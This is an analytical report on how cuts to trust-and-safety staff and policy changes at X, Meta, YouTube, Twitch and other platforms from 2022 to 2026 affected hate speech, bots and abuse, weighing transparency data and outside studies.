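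In September 2024, X published its first full transparency report since 2021, according to Digiday. Users sent X nearly 67 million reports of hateful conduct in the first half of that year, Brussels Signal (2024) reported. In those six months, X suspended 2,361 accounts for hateful conduct and removed or labelled 4.95 million posts, according to its *Global Transparency Report*. In the second half of the year, it suspended 2,326 accounts and removed or labelled 6.07 million posts. Many of the user reports may have been duplicates or unfounded, but X acted mainly against posts and almost never suspended people for hate. This is consistent with its promise to restrict the reach of hateful posts and leave most of them up.

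X also publishes a "violation rate", which for hateful conduct was 0.0057% of posts in the first half of 2024. The 0.29% that Tonneau and colleagues found is about 50 times higher. X's rate counts only the posts it acted on, so it would fall to zero if X stopped looking for hate speech. X acknowledges that the rate omits any violations it missed.

### Whether better software could have filled the gap

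Irwin, Roth's successor, had argued that Twitter relied too much on slow human review. Tonneau and colleagues tested a version of this argument on their labelled tweets, using GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, and several specialised classifiers, including Perspective. None could work without human review, because any threshold low enough to catch most of the hate also caught many posts that were merely rude or that quoted hate speech to criticise it. Newer models may do better, but the human labellers agreed with one another only moderately, which limits how accurate any model can be.

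The classifiers were much better at ranking. The 3.2% of tweets they scored highest contained about half of all hateful tweets, so a platform could use the scores to decide what moderators review first. The researchers simulated this with the moderator numbers X reported in late 2023, and it prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. In the simulation, English, French and German users got some real protection, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated.

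Hiring enough reviewers to prevent 80% of the engagement with hateful English-language tweets would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. This estimate relies on one day of data and assumes that reviewers reach tweets soon after people post them, which would be difficult in practice. Still, it suggests that Irwin was right that Twitter could get much more out of automation, but that this would come mainly from giving reviewers better queues, and that Twitter would also have needed more reviewers.

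### The argument over views

Musk's main defence was that fewer people were seeing hate speech, regardless of how much users posted. On 24 November 2022, he tweeted that views of hate speech were "down by 1/3 from pre-spike levels". His attached graph covered only 20 October to 20 November, as Business Today's *Elon Musk has a new claim* (2022) noted. Two weeks earlier, Roth had made the narrower claim that Twitter had cut views of such content in search results by about 90% from earlier levels, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fact check*.

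Musk could have been right that views of hate posts fell, even if the number of hate posts increased. Total views also depend on how many views each post gets, which visibility filtering is supposed to reduce. If the number of posts rose by 50% while total views fell by a third, average views per post must have fallen by about 56%.

Hickey and colleagues found that likes per hate post rose slightly after the purchase, which suggests that these posts did not lose more than half their audience. They used likes as a substitute for views because they had no view counts from before the purchase. In posts from 2023, where they could see both, posts with more likes also tended to have more views, with a correlation of 0.61. ISD also found no appreciable change in engagement with antisemitic tweets.

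Likes are an imperfect substitute for views, however, and visibility filtering might make them a worse one. A hidden post can still reach the author's followers, who are the most likely to approve of it, so its likes may not fall even if strangers, including the people it insults, stop seeing it. Musk's graph also covered one month, while Hickey's averages cover more than seven months after the purchase. The likes therefore cast doubt on Musk's claim but don't disprove it.

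A former Twitter employee told Fortune (2023) that the company's hate speech figures had probably left out hateful images and videos because it was checking only text. The company and outside researchers may also define hate speech differently. Hickey and colleagues point out that X now treats "cisgender", an ordinary medical and social term, as a slur.

X could use data it already has to show whether the prevalence of hate speech has fallen since the purchase. It would have to measure prevalence for several months before the purchase and for each period since. Outside reviewers would have to do the labelling, include pictures and video, and use the same definition of hate speech throughout.

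To learn whether visibility filtering was responsible, X would also need to turn the filter off for some randomly chosen users. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials of this kind with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Filtering offensive content changed how visible it was but not how users behaved. If X got the same result, Musk could fairly say that his policy protected readers, but not that it made users more polite.

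### Bots and fake locations

Musk had promised before the purchase to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". Hickey and colleagues used three methods to look for groups of accounts that seemed to be working together. They searched for accounts that posted the same run of hashtags, reposted unusually similar material, or were active at almost exactly the same times. With each method, they found about 4,000 to 4,800 accounts out of 3.1 million. Some were promoting World Cup betting, and others were campaigning about the war in Tigray, Ethiopia.

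These accounts posted about as often after Musk's purchase as before it. The team also ran random accounts through Botometer, a tool that estimates how bot-like an account is, and found higher scores after the purchase. When the team chose accounts by sampling posts, which gives more weight to accounts that post often, the difference was not statistically significant. Posts with tags for cryptocurrencies and stocks, a common sign of spam, had been declining before the purchase and increased afterwards.

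This is decent evidence that Musk had not defeated the bots by June 2023, and weaker evidence that the problem got worse. Each Botometer comparison used only 100 accounts from each period, and one of the methods for finding coordinated accounts flagged the official account of the National Basketball Association. As the paper describes it, the comparison of posting rates covers only accounts that were active in both periods, so it would miss bots that Twitter had suspended and any created later.

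A better-designed study looked at a change X made in November 2025, three years after the purchase, when it began showing the country or region from which each account appeared to operate. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. According to X, half were there and half were elsewhere. The two groups' posting had followed similar trends before the change, so the accurately located accounts are a reasonable control group. In the 14 weeks after X revealed the locations, posting by the accounts based elsewhere fell by 13.1% relative to the control group.

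The drop was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, with little or no effect in Europe. Some of the European accounts may belong to Americans who had moved and never updated their profiles. Before the change, the accounts with false locations posted more scams, cryptocurrency promotion and misleading content than the others, but they did not lean further to the left or the right. Chuai and colleagues conclude that these accounts looked at least as much like fraud as like foreign political influence.

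The study has no data from 2022, so it can't show whether foreign impostors became more common after the cuts. According to the study, X's safeguard was cheap and effective, and it did not require more moderators. The effect came from impostors posting less, since readers engaged with each of their posts about as much as before.

### Child abuse material

X's enforcement figures look best on child safety. It suspended 2.78 million accounts on child safety grounds in the first half of 2024, compared with 596,997 that Twitter suspended for child sexual exploitation in the second half of 2021. It also sent 370,588 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. The Washington Times (2024) reported that X suspended nearly 5.3 million accounts in total in those six months, compared with 1.6 million in a similar period of 2022. More than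 half of the 2024 suspensions were for child safety.

These numbers support Irwin's statement that child safety was a priority, and they make it hard to argue that X had stopped enforcing its rules in general. But they measure X's enforcement, and the amount of abuse on the site could have risen or fallen. Suspensions rise when a company gets better at finding offenders, and also when more offenders arrive. X's suspensions for child sexual exploitation fell to 1.79 million in the second half of 2024, but that doesn't prove X was trying less hard. Outsiders can rarely check how much abuse there is, because possessing the material is a crime.

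### Losing access to the data

For years, Twitter let academics collect large numbers of tweets through its API, an interface that software uses to request data directly. Thousands of papers relied on it, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review. Under Musk, the company began charging high prices for API access. It also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the Twitter data they already had, which made it riskier to keep the old tweets needed to compare the platform before and after he took over.

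The change damaged the main study while it was under way. Hickey and colleagues had been collecting ordinary posts from five time windows a day, but in 2023 they could collect from only one. To make the two periods comparable, they discarded four fifths of the earlier ordinary posts, and they left December 2022 out of the comparison because its data were incomplete. In Jezebel's *Under Elon, X Has Become a Cesspool of Hate*, Hickey said the team could not afford to keep monitoring hate speech and bots at the new prices. The study's data end in June 2023 and ISD's end in February, so neither shows whether hate speech later fell back.

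Some researchers used workarounds to collect data. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of how users discussing US immigration became more or less toxic, used a commercial service that copies posts from X's website. The service could not collect reposts. The data begin in April 2023, so they can't be used to compare the platform before and after the purchase.

Tonneau and colleagues chose a day in September 2022 because outsiders could still collect data on that scale then, so the most thorough audit of hate speech on X describes the platform just before the cuts. Repeating the audit for a day in 2024 or 2026, with the same languages and definition, would show whether hateful tweets had become a larger share of all tweets and whether X was removing fewer of them.

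Meta also restricted outside access in August 2024, when it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is better in one respect, because it includes view counts. But Meta opened it only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which shut out most commercial newsrooms a few months before Meta loosened its rules.

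## Layoffs and policy reversals at Meta, YouTube, Twitch and others, 2022 to 2024

Meta, Alphabet (the parent company of Google and YouTube) and Amazon's livestreaming site Twitch all made large cuts in the six months after Musk's first layoffs at Twitter. All three confirmed roughly how many people they laid off, but none said how many had worked on trust and safety. Most of the published figures for safety teams come from unnamed employees.

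### Cuts at Meta, Google and Twitch

Meta laid off 11,000 people in November 2022, about 13% of its workforce, according to a timeline of technology layoffs in Fortune (2023). The following spring it announced about 10,000 more job cuts, bringing the total to roughly a quarter of its original staff. The second round included staff on the security, privacy and integrity teams, according to Shacknews' *Meta's latest cuts include security & moderation layoffs* (2023), which cited Reuters.

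Meta also dropped a tool it had been testing that let outside fact-checkers add comments to articles, though its main fact-checking programme continued until 2025. The layoffs had an "outsized effect" on trust and safety, according to *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*, a summary by the Shorenstein Center, a media research centre at Harvard. The summary lists more than 40,000 layoffs at Meta, X and Google combined, across all kinds of jobs, but gives no figure for the safety jobs Meta cut.

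A Meta spokesperson declined to tell KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, how many safety jobs had been lost. Mark Zuckerberg wanted "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles", Duffy (2023) reported for CNN in *‘It’s an especially bad time’*. That put policy specialists at greater risk of losing their jobs than the engineers who maintained Meta's classifiers, whereas Twitter had cut both groups by about 80%.

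Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, a little over 6% of its workforce. Some of its safety teams seem to have lost a much larger share. Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed the Perspective classifier, shrank by at least a third, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Three people told The New York Times (*Combating Disinformation Wanes at Social Media Giants*) that YouTube had reduced its small group of misinformation policy experts, and one of them said a single person was now in charge of misinformation policy worldwide. These small teams wrote rules or built tools, so the cuts to them are weak evidence about how many people were reviewing videos.

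Twitch laid off about 50 safety employees in spring 2023, or some 15% of its trust and safety team, according to unnamed sources in NBC New York's *Twitch terminates all members of its Safety Advisory Council* (2024). *Amazon set to lay off 35% of its staff* (D'Anastasio, 2024) reports that Twitch cut more than 400 jobs across the company that year and about 500 more, or 35% of the remaining staff, in January 2024. These figures imply that Twitch had about 1,800 employees before the 2023 cuts and lost around 22% of them that year. On these rough numbers, it cut a slightly smaller share of its safety team than of its whole staff. But the 15% may cover only one of the two rounds of layoffs in 2023, and there is no figure for safety jobs lost in the larger cuts of 2024.

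A former Twitch employee told Duffy that the company had recently paid for more outside reviewers and so felt comfortable cutting its own safety staff. The employee thought this was a mistake on a live service, where moderators have to respond in real time. Outside reviewers could handle reports but weren't much help in deciding what the rules should be.

### What five companies told the Senate

Better figures came out of a US Senate hearing on child exploitation in January 2024. Afterwards, Senator Dick Durbin asked five companies, not including YouTube or Twitch, for the size of their safety staff and budgets in each year from 2019 to 2023.

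| Company | Safety staff, 2021 | Safety staff, 2022 | Safety staff, 2023 or early 2024 | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap | 3,051 | 2,593 | 2,226 | $131m (2021), $164m (2022), $135m (2023) |
| Discord (trust and safety employees only) | 81 | 79 | 90 | $34m (2021), $55m (2022), $90m (2023) |
| Meta | Not given | Over 40,000 | Around 40,000 | $5bn (2021), $6bn (2022), $5bn (2023) |
| TikTok | Not given | Not given | Over 40,000 | Over $2bn planned for 2024 |
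| X | Not given | Not given | About 2,300 | Withheld |

*Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (2024) shows that Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, cut its safety workforce by 27% between 2021 and 2023, while its daily users rose from 300 million to 400 million. It went from one safety worker for every 98,000 daily users to one for every 180,000. But Snap had hired very quickly in 2021. In 2020 it had only 1,218 safety workers, or one for every 201,000 daily users, so it still had more safety staff per user after the cuts than in 2020.

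All of Snap's losses were among contractors, whose number fell from 2,903 to 2,063, while the number of employees doing safety work rose from 148 to 163. Twitter, by contrast, kept most of its contract moderators and lost most of its safety engineers. Better software may have let Snap manage with fewer contractors, but we can't tell from its staffing figures whether users saw more abuse.

Discord, a chat service popular with people who play video games, did not make comparable cuts. According to Discord's *Questions for the Record* (2024), its spending on safety staff and tools rose from about $34 million in 2021 to $90 million in 2023, and its number of outside safety agents rose from 10 in 2019 to about 250 in 2023. Discord had much to improve, though. An eSafety inquiry covering 2022 and January 2023 found that it took a median of 13 hours to respond to reports of child exploitation in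 direct messages. TikTok's median for public posts was 5.2 minutes.

Meta (2024) argued that its restructuring had not changed its commitment to child safety, and said it still had around 40,000 people working on safety and security. The spending figures partly support this. Meta spent about as much in 2023 as in 2021, despite cutting thousands of jobs in between, but spending fell from about $6 billion in 2022 to about $5 billion in 2023. If Meta rounded both figures to the nearest billion, the real drop could be anything from almost nothing to about 30%.

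The figure of 40,000 people is even less informative. Facebook had already given the same number in 2021, and that count included outside moderators and security staff. Twitter cut four fifths of its safety engineers by losing 224 people, and Meta could lose that many engineers and still truthfully report "around 40,000" people. Meta told the senators that it did not break down its staff or budget by type of harm, so outsiders can't tell whether it protected some teams, such as child safety, while cutting others.

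Meta's answer makes it unlikely that the company dismissed most of its front-line reviewers. But its main moderation contractor in Africa said in January 2023 that it was cutting about 200 jobs, according to PYMNTS. Meta may have given that work to another firm.

TikTok (2024) gave only a current headcount and a planned budget, which can't show a trend. X Corp.'s *Written Questions for Linda Yaccarino* (2024) gave a current headcount and called the budget confidential. Most of the companies had also declined to provide a baseline shortly before the cuts. In September 2022, Senator Gary Peters asked Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Twitter how many people they had working full-time on trust and safety. According to TechCrunch's *Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Twitter dodge questions on social media*, only Twitter gave a number, 2,200, and it was unclear whether those people also did other work. X later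 gave eSafety a total for October 2022 that was nearly twice as high.

eSafety can compel companies to answer, and it asked more specific questions. Its October 2023 report lists how many languages each company's moderators covered: more than 70 at Google and TikTok, 29 at Discord, 24 at Twitch and 12 at Twitter. This tells users more about their own protection than a worldwide headcount does. But it describes a single period, so it doesn't show whether any company had dropped languages. eSafety did not verify the answers, although the law required them to be truthful. It also gave Google a formal warning for answering some questions generically or irrelevantly, and for combining figures from several services when it had asked about each one.

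### Rules the platforms dropped

In December 2020, YouTube began removing videos that falsely claimed widespread fraud, errors or glitches had changed the outcome of a past US presidential election. It stopped on 2 June 2023. In *An update on our approach to US election misinformation*, YouTube said it had removed tens of thousands of videos under the rule. It had concluded that the removals curbed some misinformation but might also restrict political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm".

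YouTube kept its other election rules. It still banned false claims that could discourage voting, calls to interfere with democratic processes, and videos that misled people about when, where or how to vote. It also continued to promote news outlets and other authoritative sources in search results and recommendations.

The reasoning is plausible, because by 2023 a video disputing the 2020 result could no longer affect the count. But false claims about one election can also make people distrust later ones, and the next campaign had already begun. YouTube published none of its two years of enforcement data, which might have helped settle the question. When reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2023) asked how YouTube had reached its conclusion, a spokesperson referred them back to the statement.

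Dropping the rule would also have lowered the prevalence of rule-breaking videos on YouTube overnight, even if viewers saw exactly the same ones.

Free Press, a campaign group, counted 17 policies that Meta, X and YouTube eliminated between November 2022 and November 2023, according to the Shorenstein Center. Meta loosened its transparency and labelling requirements for political advertisements and let users adjust how much they saw of posts that fact-checkers had rated false. X allowed political advertising again, and X and YouTube reinstated suspended accounts or let them earn money.

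The count shows that the reversals went well beyond Twitter, but it gives very different changes equal weight. Letting users decide how much disputed material they see is a smaller step than dropping a ban, and some users may prefer it. Allowing political advertisements doesn't necessarily expose anyone to more abuse.

### How far money explains the cuts

The layoffs and policy reversals are commonly attributed to financial pressure, Twitter's example and political pressure in the United States. Financial pressure best explains the layoffs, and political pressure best explains the policy reversals. Twitter's example may have made both easier, but there is little direct evidence that it did.

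Starting in March 2022, the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to above 5% in little more than a year, and investors became less willing to pay for rapid hiring. Alphabet's profit fell 26% in the third quarter of 2022 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The investment fund TCI complained that Alphabet had too many employees and that its headcount had grown 20% a year since 2017 (Fortune, 2023). Technology companies announced 97,171 job cuts in 2022, more than seven times as many as the year before.

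Most of these companies were not in serious financial trouble. Alphabet still made a profit of $13.9 billion in the quarter when its earnings fell. Snap's revenue rose 12% in 2022 and was flat in 2023. Twitch, however, was still losing money nine years after Amazon bought it.

If the companies were only saving money, they should have cut safety teams about as deeply as other teams, and some should have started before Musk bought Twitter. Snap did both. Before the purchase, it announced that it would lay off more than 1,000 of its more than 5,600 employees, or roughly 18%. The number of its employees doing safety work fell by 16% that year. The Twitch figures are limited but also consistent with cost-cutting.

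Google fits less well, because Jigsaw reportedly lost at least a third of its staff when Alphabet as a whole lost 6%. The motive could still have been financial, since a company that wants to save money may start with teams that bring in no revenue. Jackson writes that executives had begun to see trust and safety as a cost. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told Duffy that companies had built up these teams and still "all they keep getting is criticized". She suspected that Zuckerberg and other chief executives were wondering whether the investment was worth it.

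A better test would compare safety teams with other teams that earn nothing directly, such as recruiting or internal communications. If a company cut all of them by a similar amount, cost would be enough to explain the safety cuts. None of the companies has published figures that allow this comparison.

Financial pressure is a good explanation for why Meta began cutting, but it doesn't explain why spending on safety and security remained lower after business improved. Meta took in $134 billion in 2023 and could easily have afforded to spend $6 billion again. It spent $5 billion, less than 4% of its revenue.

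### Whether other companies copied Twitter

Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group critical of the platforms, told Duffy that Twitter had "provided cover" for the others by moving first. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) argues that Musk's cuts inspired Zuckerberg to follow more cautiously and on a smaller scale. Neither offers evidence from inside a company about how it made its decisions.

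The timing of the first layoffs doesn't suggest that other companies were copying Twitter. Snap cut staff before Twitter did, and Meta's first round came in the same month as Twitter's, too soon for Meta to have learned much from the results. The layoffs at Alphabet and Twitch and Meta's second round came later and could have been influenced by Twitter's. But Twitter's revenue had dropped sharply by early 2023, so it was not an encouraging example for a business that depended on advertising.

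This objection doesn't refute Paul's argument, which is about reputation. Companies might have seen that critics and reporters were focused on Twitter and concluded that a smaller cut would attract little attention. The best evidence for this would be internal messages from late 2022 or 2023 in which executives discussed Twitter while deciding which safety staff to lay off. Without such messages, it is hard to distinguish a company that copied Twitter from one that was cutting costs anyway.

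Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council in December 2022, and Twitch ended the contracts of all nine members of its Safety Advisory Council in May 2024. The Twitch council, a group of outside experts, streamers and moderators, had advised the company since 2020 on problems such as "hate raids" against marginalised groups. Twitch paid each member between $10,000 and $20,000 a year, according to NBC New York's source, so ending the contracts saved at most $180,000 a year, a tiny amount for a company that had just cut about 500 jobs.

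Twitch said it wanted "fresh, diverse perspectives" and would fill the council mainly with its ambassadors, users it had chosen for their positive influence on the site. These users know the service well but are less independent of it than an outside academic. Twitter had made a similar change 17 months earlier, but Twitch kept a council of some kind.

### Pressure from Washington

After Republicans won control of the House of Representatives in November 2022, Jim Jordan became chair of the House Judiciary Committee. In February 2023 he subpoenaed the heads of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft for records of their contacts with the government about removing content. Missouri and Louisiana were already suing the Biden administration, arguing that officials had coerced platforms into suppressing lawful speech about COVID-19 and elections. In July 2023 a federal judge barred many officials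 from pressing platforms to remove protected speech. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge in June 2024, holding in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs had no standing because they had not adequately linked the harm they described to the officials' conduct.

Jackson writes that there was little evidence for the wider Republican claim that platforms were biased against conservatives. But the complaint about government pressure had some basis. In August 2024, Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove some COVID-19 posts, and that he regretted not objecting more openly. He added that Meta had made the final decisions itself.

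If fear of Republicans drove the retreat, companies should have relaxed rules on the subjects Republicans were contesting, such as elections and COVID-19, even when doing so saved little money, and left their rules on child abuse or spam alone. YouTube's change fits this pattern closely. It applied only to past US presidential elections, and the company can't have saved much by no longer removing tens of thousands of videos over two years. The change came less than four months after Jordan's subpoena and a month before the court order, so the order can't have caused it.

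The timing is also consistent with YouTube's explanation that the rule had outlived its purpose. Internal documents might show whether the company was more worried about Congress or about restricting debate, and whether it had considered dropping the rule before Republicans took the House.

Politics is a weaker explanation for the layoffs. Meta's first round and Alphabet's came before the subpoenas, and Congress had no obvious reason to care how many recruiters or hardware engineers they employed. But politics might help explain which teams lost the most people in each round. YouTube's misinformation experts worked on the subject that Republicans objected to most, and Jackson writes that industry leaders who wanted more action on misinformation faced professional, legal and physical risks. To test this, outsiders would need staff numbers for each type of harm. If misinformation teams had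 shrunk by half while child safety teams stayed the same size, cost alone would be a poor explanation.

At a professional conference in July 2025, trust and safety workers told Platformer that new laws in the United States and abroad had forced their employers to pay more attention to child safety. But American law gave the platforms little reason to keep their rules on political speech. Jevin West, an information scientist at the University of Washington, told Duffy that US lawmakers had produced "a lot of political theater" and few new rules.

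## Meta's looser rules of 2025 and its replacement of human reviewers in 2026

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would narrow its rules and stop using automated systems to enforce many of them. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) complained that governments and "legacy media" had pushed for more and more censorship, and said the company should return to its roots in free expression. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had been "censoring too much trivial content", according to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* (2026).

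Meta's earlier layoffs had left fewer people doing safety work, and the new policy changed what those people and the company's software were supposed to catch.

### The January changes

Meta narrowed its rule against hate speech. Users could now call gay and transgender people "abnormal" or "mentally ill", as the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD pointed out. The new rule also allowed some posts targeting immigrants, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Reviewers have to leave these posts up even if someone reports them, and Meta no longer counts them as violations in its statistics.

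Meta also cut back its proactive detection. It kept searching for illegal material and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations it would rely more on users' reports, though it would still hide bullying from teenagers without waiting for a report. Reports work best when a post has an obvious victim who sees it, so they work badly in a group whose members all enjoy the abuse.

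The change was probably smaller for bullying than it sounds, because Meta already relied heavily on user reports. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) explained that a sexual insult may be a joke between close friends but harassment from anyone else, a distinction that software struggles to make.

Where automated enforcement remained, Meta required more confidence before it removed a post. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company audited its systems and turned off those that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers additional signals, raised enforcement thresholds and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. Higher thresholds reduce wrongful removals but also leave more abusive posts up.

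Ending fact-checking in the United States had a different effect, because fact-checkers could never delete posts. When they rated a post false, Meta labelled it and showed it to fewer people. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections that appear beneath a post. A note doesn't reduce the post's reach. Engadget reported that Meta began testing the notes in early 2025 but at first gave no figures for how often they appeared or how well they worked.

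Meta also stopped limiting the visibility of political posts and began recommending them more, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). This exposed more people to political arguments while the other changes were taking effect, though it did not involve removing posts.

### How Meta cut its mistakes

Meta had good reason to worry about wrongful removals, even if Zuckerberg may also have wanted to please the incoming president. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes, not counting removals made to fight large spam attacks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group, was encouraged that Meta admitted automated flagging had caused many errors, some of which had heavily censored LGBTQ content.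 EFF hoped Meta would relax its restrictions on everyone's speech, not just on contested political topics.

By Meta's count, it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%, measured weekly. Engadget noted that Meta hadn't explained how it calculated the 50% figure. The method matters because a company that removes half as many posts will make half as many wrongful removals even if its judgment doesn't improve.

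Meta was removing less content. In the first quarter of 2025 it took action on 3.4 million hateful posts on Facebook, the fewest since 2018. Its spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million from one quarter to the next.

Enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better test of judgment. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first official worldwide figures, of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 they were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's judgment seems to have improved, but the gain on Facebook could be anywhere from 1 to 11 percentage points, and the early estimate may not have covered the same kinds of removal.

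Meta also emphasised that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts. That percentage is small mainly because most posts are harmless and no system acts on them. Among removals on Facebook, about one in eleven was wrong.

A hypothetical example shows how these figures fit together. A platform removes 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly. It then raises its threshold for removal and takes down only 50, four of them wrongly. Mistakes fall by 73% and precision rises from 85% to 92%, which is close to what Meta reported. But correct removals also fall from 85 to 46, so 39 more posts that break the platform's rules stay up.

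The real trade-off is harder to calculate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) found from Meta's transparency data that automated removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, Ynetnews reported. These totals can't cover every type of content, because Meta removed more than 20 million posts for violent and graphic content alone in the second quarter of 2025, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

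If Meta's estimated error rate applied to the 35 million removals, at most 7 million of them were mistakes. Removals fell by 17.8 million, so even if Meta had eliminated every mistake, it would still have made at least 10.8 million fewer correct removals. The narrower rules would have allowed some of those posts, and the rest were probably violations that the software no longer caught. User reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Upholding every additional report would have replaced about 3% of the lost removals.

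### Prevalence under narrower rules

Meta's main evidence that users were still safe was prevalence, its estimate of the share of views that fall on rule-breaking material. Meta repeatedly reported that prevalence had stayed consistent "across most problem areas". Bullying on Facebook was one of the first exceptions. It rose from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, or about one more view in every 10,000. Meta attributed the rise to a spike in March.

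Violent and graphic content increased much more. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and its other reports give these figures for Facebook:

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and its work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
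| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | "Real world events" |

Prevalence roughly tripled in eighteen months, a rise that is easy to miss because Meta's summaries generally compare each reporting period with the one before. The new labelling accounts for an unknown part of the rise, so the increase does not mean that users saw three times as much gore. But Meta acknowledged that its effort to reduce mistakes had raised the figure in the second quarter of 2025, and the figure fell by about a fifth when Meta adjusted its proactive detection later that year. By Meta's own explanation, detection substantially affected what people saw.

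Meta's proactive rate, the share of removed posts that it found before users reported them, did not reflect the rise in prevalence. The rate for violent posts was 97% in the second quarter of 2025, the same quarter in which Meta said prevalence was rising.

A more basic problem with the hate speech figures is that Meta changed what counted as hateful conduct in January 2025. A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". Suppose that 5 of every 10,000 views showed hate speech under the old rules, and that this doubled to 10 after January. If the new rules allow half of that speech, Meta will measure 5 again and correctly report no increase.

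Hate speech may not have doubled, but Meta's figures can't rule out that it did. Figures from after January 2025 can be compared with one another, as long as the labelling stays the same. To compare them with 2024, Meta would need to label a sample of recent views twice, once under each set of rules.

Three campaign groups surveyed 7,000 active users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, primarily women and LGBTQ people, according to UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025). Two thirds said they had witnessed harmful content, and more than 90% felt less protected from it, 404 Media reported. The new rules were most likely to affect these users, so their experience is relevant, but the percentages don't describe Meta's users in general. Many respondents may also have felt less protected because they had read about the policy.

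Meta did more about the severe harms it had promised to keep looking for. Its apps sent 1.7 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.6 million in the fourth. Meta also set up a dedicated team to find accounts involved in smuggling people, weapons and drugs. As with X's suspensions, the increase in reports could reflect better detection or more abuse, but it is consistent with Meta's claim that it had moved its effort to the worst violations.

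### Comments on lawmakers' posts

The most detailed outside evidence comes from *Safety Off*, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate published on 9 June 2026. The group wasn't a neutral observer, because it had already forecast that Meta's changes could lead to at least 277 million more encounters a year with hate speech and other harmful content. US lawmakers quoted that figure in a letter (Office of Rep. Bell, 2025).

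CCDH chose the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. It collected nearly 8 million comments on their posts from the six months before the changes and the six months after. It then used a classifier built on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to identify comments that probably broke Meta's rules on violent threats, hateful conduct, or bullying and harassment.

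Abusive comments more than tripled, from about 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). But total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The last two columns below adjust for this.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
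| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Harassment grew only as fast as the number of comments. Threats and hate became about 70% more common per comment, a large increase but much less than the fourfold rise reported in headlines. Growth in the number of comments accounts for nearly half of the additional threats and hateful comments.

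The total number of threats matters more than the rate to a lawmaker deciding whether to hold a public meeting, but the rate is better for judging whether Meta's enforcement got worse. Meta may also be partly responsible for the growth in comments, because it had decided to recommend more political posts.

CCDH judged all the comments by Meta's current rules, so the definition of abuse was the same in both periods. This is an important advantage over Meta's prevalence figures, but the counts leave out insults that Meta banned in 2024 and now allows.

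The classifier is harder to assess. CCDH's researchers checked its results by hand and put its accuracy at about 79%, Ynetnews reported. This probably means that people agreed with the classifier on about 79% of the comments it flagged, or that it scored 79% on a test set with a larger share of abuse. It can't mean that the classifier labelled 79% of all the comments correctly, because it flagged only about 1.3% of them, and a 21% error rate would mean that it had missed well over a million abusive comments. If the 79% applies to flagged comments, the 7,600 threats would shrink to about 6,000. The comparison between the two periods would still hold if the classifier made the same kinds of mistake in both, but it might not if political insults changed after the election in ways that confused it.

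CCDH could collect only comments that were still online. Its counts therefore depend on both how much abuse people posted and how much of it Meta failed to remove, with no way to separate the two.

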